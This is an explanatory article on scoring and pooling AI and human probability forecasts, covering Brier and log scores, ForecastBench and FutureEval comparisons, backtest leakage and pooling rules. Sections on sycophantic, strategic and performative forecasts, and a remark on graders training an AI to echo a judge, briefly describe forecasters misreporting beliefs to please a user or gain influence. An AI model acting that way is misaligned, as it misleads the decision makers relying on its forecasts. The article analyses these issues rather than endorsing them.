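# Combining AI and human probability forecasts when the AI may be the better forecaster

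## Forecasts, scores and graders

Forecast combination is the practice of turning several probabilities for the same event into one number that somebody can act on. Until recently the forecasters were people or statistical models. Language models have now joined them, and neither the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* nor Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a clear gap between the best AI systems and the best humans. (Superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. ForecastBench is the Institute's running test of people and AI systems on questions about the future.)

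Suppose a ministry of agriculture has ordered an expensive emergency shipment of grain. It can still cancel, which is safe if a neighbouring country lifts its export ban by 30 June. A panel of experienced human forecasters gives a 70% chance that the ban will be lifted by then, and an AI system gives 95%. Cancelling and then going without grain would cost four times as much as paying for an unneeded shipment. If p is the probability that the ban is lifted in time, cancelling has an expected cost of 4(1 − p) and keeping the order has an expected cost of p, so cancelling is cheaper only when p is above 80%. The ministry has to settle on one probability, because it should keep the order if it uses the panel's forecast and cancel if it uses the AI's.

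Both numbers are probability forecasts, which are estimates from 0 to 1 of how likely an event is by a given date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the question must come with a criterion and a date for settling it, and that the forecaster may use only information available before the forecast. The resolution is the recorded outcome, here 1 if the ban has ended by 30 June and 0 if it has not. The criterion needs careful wording because, if the neighbour allows wheat exports but not maize, the panel and the AI may turn out to have answered different questions.

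### Scoring the two forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The two common ones, for a forecast p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

$$\text{Brier}(p,y) = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{Log}(p,y) = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first to Brier (1950) and the second to Good (1952). The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The ministry's two forecasts would score as follows.

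| Forecast | Brier, ban lifted | Brier, ban stays | Log, ban lifted | Log, ban stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 70% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| AI, 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The AI beats the panel by 0.0875 Brier points if the ban goes and loses by 0.4125 if it stays. It can therefore expect the better Brier score only if the real chance is above 82.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The break-even point is higher, at about 85.4%, under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more heavily. If the real chance were 84%, the AI would do better in the long run under the Brier score, but the panel would do better under the logarithmic score. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel point out that good scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

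Somebody therefore has to choose a scoring rule, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) ties that choice to the decisions people make using forecasts. A decision maker who acts above some threshold, like the ministry with its 80%, suffers a loss whenever the forecast falls on the wrong side of it. The Brier score averages these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The logarithmic score gives increasing weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, and its penalty is infinite if a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in the paper, found it unacceptable to treat this error as "an unforgivable sin". In a contest to predict solar flares a day ahead, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite mean logarithmic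 score.

There is still a case for the logarithmic score when the event is a rare disaster. Suppose its real chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. That tenfold error worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected logarithmic score by about 25%, so a ministry worried about famine would want the logarithmic score.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

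$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 \;=\; p^2-2pq+q \;=\; (p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The squared term is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6, reports it, and expects a penalty of 0.24. If the ministry's panel believes 70% but announces 95% to sound decisive, its expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.2725.

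Many natural-looking scoring rules fail this test. One example is to penalize the absolute distance between forecast and outcome instead of the squared distance. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Training or paying forecasters by this rule would therefore encourage them to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has its only minimum at p = q. Neither proof applies to a forecaster who cares about something besides the expected score, such as coming first in a contest, gaining influence over the final forecast or affecting whether the event happens.

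### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. If the AI is calibrated, about one in twenty of the events to which it gives 95% will not happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without much skill. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes a "climatological" forecaster who ignores today's weather and always issues the long-run average. This forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but is little help to anyone making a decision about tomorrow.

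It lacks sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts. For yes/no events, a sharp forecaster goes close to 0 or 1, and Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. The Brier score rewards both sharpness and calibration. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that, for yes/no events, the mean Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, minus sharpness, plus a penalty for miscalibration. Sharpness in this formula is the variance of the true event rates across the different forecast values.

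Suppose governments lift 40% of export bans within the period asked about. A forecaster who says 40% every time is calibrated and has a mean Brier score of 0.24. A second forecaster sorts the same bans into two equal groups, says 70% for one and 10% for the other, and is right about both rates. The second forecaster is also calibrated but is sharper, which lowers the mean score by 0.09, to 0.15.

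Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record, and a single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the panel is right and the true chance that the ban ends is exactly 70%. The AI's overconfident forecast of 95% still gets the better score whenever the ban ends, which is 70% of the time. Over twenty independent questions of the same kind, the chance that the AI has the better mean Brier score falls to about 11%. Real forecasters usually differ by much less than 25 percentage points, so it takes more questions to tell them apart.

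### Four kinds of grader

A grader is whatever decides how good a forecast was. The grader so far has been the outcome, which, unlike the alternatives, can grade a forecaster of any ability. The ministry can see on 30 June whether ships are leaving port without understanding how the AI reached 95%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes the same observation about chess. People who would lose every game to a chess engine can still count its wins, but they can't say whether a particular move was correct. Fluri and colleagues call humans "poor proxies for ground truth" for judging moves.

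Comparing forecasters by outcomes requires that they answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that otherwise the difficulty of the questions gets mixed up with the forecaster's skill, as when one meteorologist works where the weather is steadier.

A human judge can grade a forecast without waiting for the outcome by assessing the forecast and its reasons. But this can penalize accurate forecasts when the judge knows less than the forecaster. Suppose the ministry's analyst believes the chance is 70% and grades each forecast by the Brier score she expects it to get. By the identity above, she gives a report of p a score of (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, so the best-graded report is 70%, whatever the AI knows. If the true chance is 95%, an AI that correctly reports 95% gets a worse grade than one that reports 70%. An AI trained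 on her grades would learn to predict the analyst's belief. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let less able judges evaluate or train more able AI systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising a stronger AI system with a weaker overseer.

A human baseline is the record of good human forecasters against which an AI is compared. It is used in two ways. When outcomes are available, the baseline is only a reference point, and an AI can pass it and still show measurable improvement. The weakness is then in the comparison between the humans and the AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that ForecastBench's superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, while the AI systems answer another set today. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but by its own account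 the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". When outcomes are not available, the baseline becomes the target, and an AI gets a better grade the closer it comes to the superforecasters. Every departure from their forecasts then counts as an error, even when it is an improvement.

Other forecasters can also do the grading. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster in one group predicts the median forecast of another group and earns more the closer the prediction comes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which proposes the method, acknowledges that a forecaster who has read an informative article in an uncommon language does best to ignore it if the others won't have seen it. The paper suggests using large teams, because if each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them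 miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with a pattern that only the AI can detect, since each person's chance of finding it is zero.

### Questions that resolve soon, late or never

The ministry's question determines which of these graders it can use. The export ban question resolves within months, and for questions like that, the outcome is enough to grade the forecasts. The ministry can collect a few hundred such questions, score the panel and the AI on them, and learn how much to trust each.

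"Will Vladimir Putin be president of Russia at the end of 2030?", one of Harford's examples, will resolve as clearly as the export ban question, but years after anyone needs the answer. By then, developers will have replaced the AI system that made the forecast several times. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty for forecasts of catastrophe, where feedback on accuracy is slow and there is no reliable short-run proxy for the long-run outcome. Until the question resolves, the forecast can be graded only by the human judge, against the human baseline used as a target, or by other forecasters. A record on short-term questions is indirect evidence, relevant only if forecasters who predict the next three months well also predict the next five years well, and no outcome can confirm that in time.

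Some questions never resolve. If the ministry cancels its order, nobody will observe what the bread price would have been had it kept the order. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the causal effects of policies as a standard case, and most questions a government asks before acting are of this kind.

A policy's effect can't be scored by asking a pair of conditional questions, such as how many people will die in an epidemic if the government mandates masks and how many will die if it doesn't. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues explain that the difference between the two answers is not the effect of the mandate, because governments tend to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore correctly predict more deaths with the mandate. Only one of the two conditions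 comes true, so the outcome can grade at most half of the comparison. Because no outcome ever reveals the effect itself, forecasts of it have to be graded by human judges, by agreement with a human baseline, or by other forecasters, and a sufficiently good AI can be better than all three.

### Copied, sycophantic, strategic and performative forecasts

A forecast with a good score may still add less than it seems to, or do harm. The ministry could face any of four distinct cases.

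A copied forecast mostly repeats a market price or crowd estimate that the forecaster has seen. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters may receive the current price, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) finds that repeating it scores about 81.5 on a 100-point accuracy index. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked those with enough resolved market questions. Among those checked, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. If the ministry's AI had copied its 95% from a betting market, the ministry could have got the same number from the market for free.

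A sycophantic forecast moves further towards what the user or judge seems to believe than the evidence in that belief warrants. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) stresses that some movement is reasonable, because a person's opinion can carry information. Suppose the minister remarks, without giving reasons, that the ban will surely stay, and the AI's probability of the ban ending drops from 95% to 80%. By Bayes' rule, that drop is right only if the minister was 4.75 times as likely to make the remark when the ban was going to stay as when it was going to end.

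A forecast is strategic when the forecaster reports something other than her belief to serve a goal, such as weight, rank or influence. Srinivasan and colleagues analyse a forecaster who is paid according to how closely her report matches the report of a later forecaster, who has read hers. If the later forecaster has little other information, the first can gain by misleading him.

Publishing a performative forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts. If the ministry announces the AI's 95% forecast that the neighbour will lift its ban, traders may release the grain they have been hoarding, prices may fall, and the neighbour may lose its reason for the ban. The AI would then receive a Brier score of 0.0025 for predicting an event that its forecast helped cause.

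## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans in 2026

Two ongoing comparisons, ForecastBench and Metaculus' FutureEval, provide most of the evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. Both ask questions before anyone knows the answers. Earlier claims that AI had overtaken people relied on questions about past events, which can easily make a forecaster look better than it is.

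### How tests on past events go wrong

Suppose a company offers the ministry an AI forecaster and reports its Brier score on 200 export bans from 2024 and 2025. This is a backtest, in which the AI forecasts events that have already happened as if from an earlier date. Backtests are quick, but the AI may have seen the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) calls this temporal leakage and describes several ways it can happen.

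The answer may be in the model's training data, which sometimes covers events after the official cutoff date. It may also appear in search results. A search limited to pages from before March 2024 filters by the date the search engine has on file, and the publisher may have rewritten the page since then.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose the company runs its backtest in January 2026 and includes only questions that have already resolved. One of them, written in 2024, asks whether a certain ban will end by December 2027. That question can be in the test only if the ban has already ended, because it can't resolve No before the deadline. An AI that answers 100% to every such question would get a perfect score on them without knowing anything about grain.

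A bot tested on past questions can appear to beat human forecasters if it finds the answers to even a few of them, a problem known as leakage. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot that it described as superhuman. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus of its own analyses, the bot had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. If a bot exactly as good as the crowd had found the answers to four average questions, its lead would have been slightly larger than this. Metaculus considers leakage plausible here, partly because of faulty dates on the articles the bot retrieved.

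The bot also beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, a correction that stretches or shrinks probabilities to fit outcomes better. Its raw score was 0.0999, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. The result did not hold up when the researcher Danny Halawi informally checked it on other questions. Metaculus is also wary of another backtest, in which an AI scored 0.108 on two resolved rounds of ForecastBench and the superforecasters scored 0.111.

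Live tests prevent these leaks. As Epoch AI points out about ForecastBench, a model can't have trained on an outcome that nobody knows yet. But researchers have to wait for every result, and nobody can rerun the test later under the same conditions because the web keeps changing. Live tests also don't stop an AI from copying other people's published forecasts.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench uses dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates, using series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. A typical one asks whether a figure will be higher on some future date than it is today. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people are already betting on or predicting the outcomes.

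Developers may enter almost any kind of system, including ones that use search tools, have extra training or combine several models. An entry appears on a preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. It takes 50 days to reach the main leaderboard, so every system there is at least seven weeks old.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, so ForecastBench has to adjust for any difference in difficulty between those questions and today's. A standard way to do this splits each Brier score into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question:

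$$B_{ij} = a_i + d_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is forecaster i's score on question j, $d_j$ is the question's difficulty, $e_{ij}$ is noise, and $a_i$ is the forecaster's difficulty-adjusted score, which is used for the comparison. The two sets of questions need something in common, such as a forecaster who answered both.

Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an older AI model scored 0.16, where lower is better. On the 2026 questions, the older model scores 0.20 and a new AI scores 0.14. If the older model did 0.04 worse only because the 2026 questions were harder, the new AI's adjusted score is 0.10, level with the superforecasters. But a model from 2024 also has less information about the world of 2026. If that accounts for half of the decline, the new AI's adjusted score should be 0.12, which is still behind the superforecasters. The error from attributing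 the whole decline to harder questions is likely to grow as the human baseline ages.

Since March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has reported the results on the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that always guessing 50% scores 50% on the index and perfect foresight scores 100%, which is consistent with the formula 100(1 − √Brier). When the index came out, the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, which would correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 under that formula. Comparing index values from different months is risky because, as Dominus notes, the scale's reference point moves.

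### The parity result of July 2026

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model in their sample, had a Brier score of 0.101, and called the gap to the superforecasters modest. They also mentioned a podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver estimated that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

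Cowen's guess looks more plausible now. In July 2026, soon after Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models forecast. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

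The Institute tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these comes close to the usual threshold of 0.05. If the gaps stayed the same as more questions resolved, Google DeepMind's would become significant with a little over twice as much data, and Cassi's with about 50 times as much. But Cassi's system had the best score among a large number of entries, so its score was probably helped by some luck.

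Cassi's system was the first AI to outscore the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers these questions the more telling comparison because they often call for judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions suit a machine that can look up long data series and work out base rates. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions.

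### Good Judgment's objections

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of its objections concern facts that anyone can check.

Its main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The Institute had already conceded much of this. In its list of caveats, it notes the age of the baseline, warns that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and describes the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It also promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November after conversations with people at the Institute, still cited the July post as the evidence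 from ForecastBench.

A new round in the 2024 format would not satisfy Good Judgment, because the superforecasters worked largely alone that year and did little updating. They normally argue with each other and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment cites randomised experiments in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. Taking the median of many separate forecasts recovers some of the benefit of a group, but it doesn't let members share what they have read. ForecastBench may therefore understate what a superforecaster team can do, and the Institute's caveats don't cover this.

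Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases settle both, so they are closer to dataset questions than to the unusual problems clients bring. This weakens the Institute's argument that success on market questions shows judgement. It is also unclear how much of that success comes from copying the market price.

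Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters are still ahead is weaker. The company describes a Financial Times backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but this is very weak evidence that the superforecasters are better, because a forecast of 100% scores only 0.01 Brier points better than one of 90% when it is right and 0.19 points worse when it is wrong. Good Judgment also reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

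It also cited Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten the bots "by a large margin". That was true of the results available then, but Metaculus has since published two more seasons.

### FutureEval: the same questions for both sides

FutureEval avoids ForecastBench's main weakness because its professionals and bots answer the same questions at the same time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring results*, which cover January to April 2026, ten professionals had three days for each question. Metaculus chose them for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which also addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of the three days, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

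For yes/no questions, each side's forecast was the median of its ten members. Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions that counted. (Choosing strong bots matters: in the summer season a team of all 274 did far worse than the top ten.)

The comparison uses a head-to-head version of the logarithmic score. If a question resolves Yes, the bot team's score is

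$$100\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right),$$

and if it resolves No, the same formula applies to the probabilities of No. Suppose the bots say 80% and the professionals say 70%. The bots gain 13.4 points if the event happens and lose 40.5 if it doesn't. A score of zero means a tie, and negative averages favour the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
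|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By spring 2026, they gave it about 1% less. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but less precise. Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points. Together these imply a standard error of about 3.2, which gives the approximate interval in the table. Wilson finds no significant change between spring and summer (p = 0.784), so the large improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026.

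The professionals had the better score on 64% of the 99 spring questions, which would be very unlikely if each side had an equal chance of winning each question. The average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. But winning often by small amounts doesn't prove greater accuracy, because an overconfident forecaster has the same pattern. The ministry's AI would show it if it said 95% when the true chance was 70%.

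The bots also did worse on yes/no questions, where they trailed by 2.51, than on numerical ones, where they led by 3.47. That difference might matter to a ministry that asks mostly yes/no questions, although Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

Individual professionals still look stronger than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In summer, four professionals did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Some of this advantage comes from the format. In spring, each professional could read the other nine forecasts before finalizing their own, so their individual scores benefited from the group. The ranking also adds up points over all questions, which puts bots that leave some unanswered at a disadvantage. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came fifteenth in the combined spring ranking after answering only 71 of the 99 questions, but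 its average score would have put it fifth, though with a very wide confidence interval. The team comparison is the better guide to which side forecasts more accurately, and it shows no detectable difference.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest between AI systems and people, open to "forecasters new and experienced" (Metaculus, 2026). In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, partway through the summer season, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). An AI went on to win that season, becoming the first to win the Cup (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, September 2026).

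A win in an open contest is weaker evidence than FutureEval's team comparison. Winning a large contest takes both skill and luck, and a human entrant with a job may spend ten minutes on a question that a bot researches at length. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, mainly because an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's documents.

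### What parity means

Parity here means that nobody has detected a difference between the best AI systems and the best humans on short-term questions that resolve, not that anyone has shown them to be equal. If the true gap on FutureEval were 2 points and scores varied as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. The spring season had 99. A 2-point gap may not matter to the ministry, since it means giving the actual outcome a probability about 2% higher or lower in relative terms. But the summer interval still includes a gap three times as large in either direction.

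Alexander goes further and writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence for "beat" is the Cup result and Cassi's lead on ForecastBench's market questions, but the professionals finished slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons of FutureEval. The trend favours Alexander's claim, and a system entered today may well be better than those tested. But the results don't cover conditional questions, on which Alexander reports that AI still trails the best superforecasters, or forecasts many years ahead.

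Two forecasters can also have the same average score and still disagree on most questions. In spring, the professionals and the bots had nearly the same average score, even though each side did better on many individual questions. Similar averages therefore give the ministry no reason to expect its panel and its AI to agree about the export ban. When the panel's forecast is 70% and the AI's is 95%, the ministry can't tell from their average scores which one to believe.

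## Rules for turning several probabilities into one

The ministry has a forecast of 70% from its panel and one of 95% from its AI, and it needs a single number. A pool is a rule that produces one. The simplest is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$p_{\text{lin}}=\sum_i w_i\,p_i ,$$

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, it gives 82.5%. The median gives the same answer here, because the usual convention with two forecasts is to average them. With three forecasts the mean and the median can be far apart. If an old statistical model gives 10%, the mean drops to 58.3% but the median only to 70%.

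The logarithmic pool works with odds, p/(1 − p), and takes their weighted geometric mean:

$$\frac{p_{\log}}{1-p_{\log}}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

The panel's odds are 2.33 to 1 and the AI's are 19 to 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(2.33 × 19) = 6.66 to 1, which is a probability of 86.9%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, odds of 6.66 (about 87%) become 17.2 (94.5%). Each probability is right under a different assumption about what the forecasters know.

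| Rule | Result | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 82.5% | One forecaster has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that one |
| Logarithmic pool | 86.9% | Both weigh the same evidence, with random errors of similar size in their log odds |
| Extremized, d = 1.5 | 94.5% | Each has some evidence that the other lacks |
| Extremized, d = 2 | 97.8% | They have no evidence in common |

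All four results are above 80%, the point at which the ministry should cancel its grain order. But the choice of pool matters if the ministry trusts the panel more than the AI. The linear pool reaches 80% only if the AI gets at least 40% of the weight, while the logarithmic pool reaches it with 26%.

### Shared and private evidence

The last row of the table follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose both forecasters start from 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The panel's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33 and the AI's by 19. If the two sets of evidence are independent once we know whether the ban ends, someone who had both would multiply the odds by 2.33 × 19 = 44.3 and arrive at 97.8%. That is higher than either forecast because each forecaster has separate reasons to expect the ban to end.

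Extremizing also depends on the starting point. Suppose 90% of such bans end in time, and everyone knows it. The panel's 70% then implies that its private evidence suggests the ban will stay. The logarithmic pool of 86.9% is now below the starting point, so extremizing should lower it. With d = 1.5, the answer becomes 85.1% instead of 94.5%.

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) studied how well a pool can do when nobody knows how the experts' evidence overlaps. They measured a pool's improvement over the starting point as a share of the improvement available to someone with all the evidence. With two experts, picking one at random guarantees 50% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 70.6%, and averaging and then extremizing (moving the average further from the starting point) guarantees 76.0%. The ideal amount of extremizing is zero if the experts'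 evidence is identical and large if it is independent.

These guarantees require that additional evidence has diminishing returns, which isn't always true. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, each of two experts sees a different coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Each expert correctly says 50%. Together they know the answer, but no pooling rule can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

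### News that everyone sees

Suppose the neighbour now reports a poor harvest, and this news is ten times as likely if the ban will stay than if it will end. Bayes' rule divides everyone's odds by ten, which lowers the panel's probability to 18.9% and the AI's to 65.5%. The ministry can pool the old forecasts and then update the result, or it can ask for new forecasts and pool those.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
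|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 32.0% | 42.2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Extremized, d = 1.5 | 63.2% | 35.2% |

Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call a pool externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether you update the forecasts on shared evidence before or after pooling them. The logarithmic pool has this property as long as its weights add up to 1.

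With fixed weights, the linear pool gives different answers depending on whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling, because the news should also change the weights. If either the panel or the AI has the right probability, the poor harvest is evidence for the panel, since the AI's forecast made such news less likely. The chance that the AI is right drops from 50% to 28%. With weights of 28% on the AI and 72% on the panel, updating and then pooling gives 32.0%, the same as pooling and then updating.

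Extremizing fails because an exponent of 1.5 counts the harvest report one and a half times, although both forecasters have read the same report. The remedy is to extremize away from the probability implied by the public evidence alone. The report lowers that probability from 50% to 9.1%, and extremizing the updated forecasts away from 9.1% gives 63.2% again.

The logarithmic pool also has a weakness, which *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* discusses. The pool's result depends on how people divide up the outcomes, for example on whether the ministry asks separately about a full lifting of the ban and a lifting for wheat only.

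| Outcome | Panel | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full lifting | 5% | 90% |
| Wheat only | 65% | 5% |
| Ban stays | 30% | 5% |

The panel still gives 70% to some kind of lifting, and the AI still gives 95%. But if the ministry takes the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescales the results to add up to 100%, the chance of some lifting falls from 86.9% to 76.2%, and the ministry should keep the grain order. The linear pool gives 82.5% either way. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) state in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that, with more than two outcomes, only the linear pool both keeps any probability on which everyone agrees and bases the result for an event solely on the forecasts for that event. The linear pool isn't externally Bayesian, so no pool has all three properties.

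The logarithmic pool is also very sensitive to extreme forecasts. If the AI gave 99.99% instead of 95%, the logarithmic pool would rise to 99.3%, while the linear pool would rise only to 85.0%. In the logarithmic pool, a forecast of exactly 100% would override the panel. This is one reason to cap an AI's forecasts before pooling them, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots cap theirs.

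### Each scoring rule has its own pool

Neyman and Roughgarden also show that choosing a scoring rule suggests a pool. Let g(p) be how much better a forecast of p scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. For the Brier score and the logarithmic score,

$$g_{\text{Brier}}(p)=p^2-(1-p)^2=2p-1, \qquad g_{\text{log}}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Their method averages the values of g and then finds the probability that corresponds to the average:

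$$g(p^*)=\sum_i w_i\,g(p_i).$$

Under the Brier score, this means averaging the probabilities (the linear pool). Under the logarithmic score, it means averaging the log odds (the logarithmic pool).

The method guarantees an improvement over picking a forecaster at random. If the ban ends, the average Brier penalty of the panel and the AI is 0.0463, while the linear pool's forecast of 82.5% gets 0.0306. If the ban stays, the average is 0.6963 and the pool gets 0.6806. The pool is better by 0.0156 either way, and no other forecast guarantees as much. A forecast of 86.9% would beat the average by 0.0292 if the ban ended, but would do worse than the average by 0.0596 if it stayed. Under the logarithmic score, 86.9% is the forecast that beats the average penalty by the same amount, 0.064, in both cases.

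This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't account for how the evidence overlaps, so it doesn't show that the linear pool has the best expected Brier score. A ministry that knows its panel and AI have separate sources can expect a better score if it gives up the guarantee and extremizes.

### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are too cautious

Suppose half of all export bans end in time, and two analysts each have a source that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other's. Each analyst says 80% when her source expects the ban to end and 20% when it doesn't, so both are calibrated. When both say 80%, their linear pool (an average) is also 80%. But the ban ends in 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of these cases, because two sources that agree are right more often than one.

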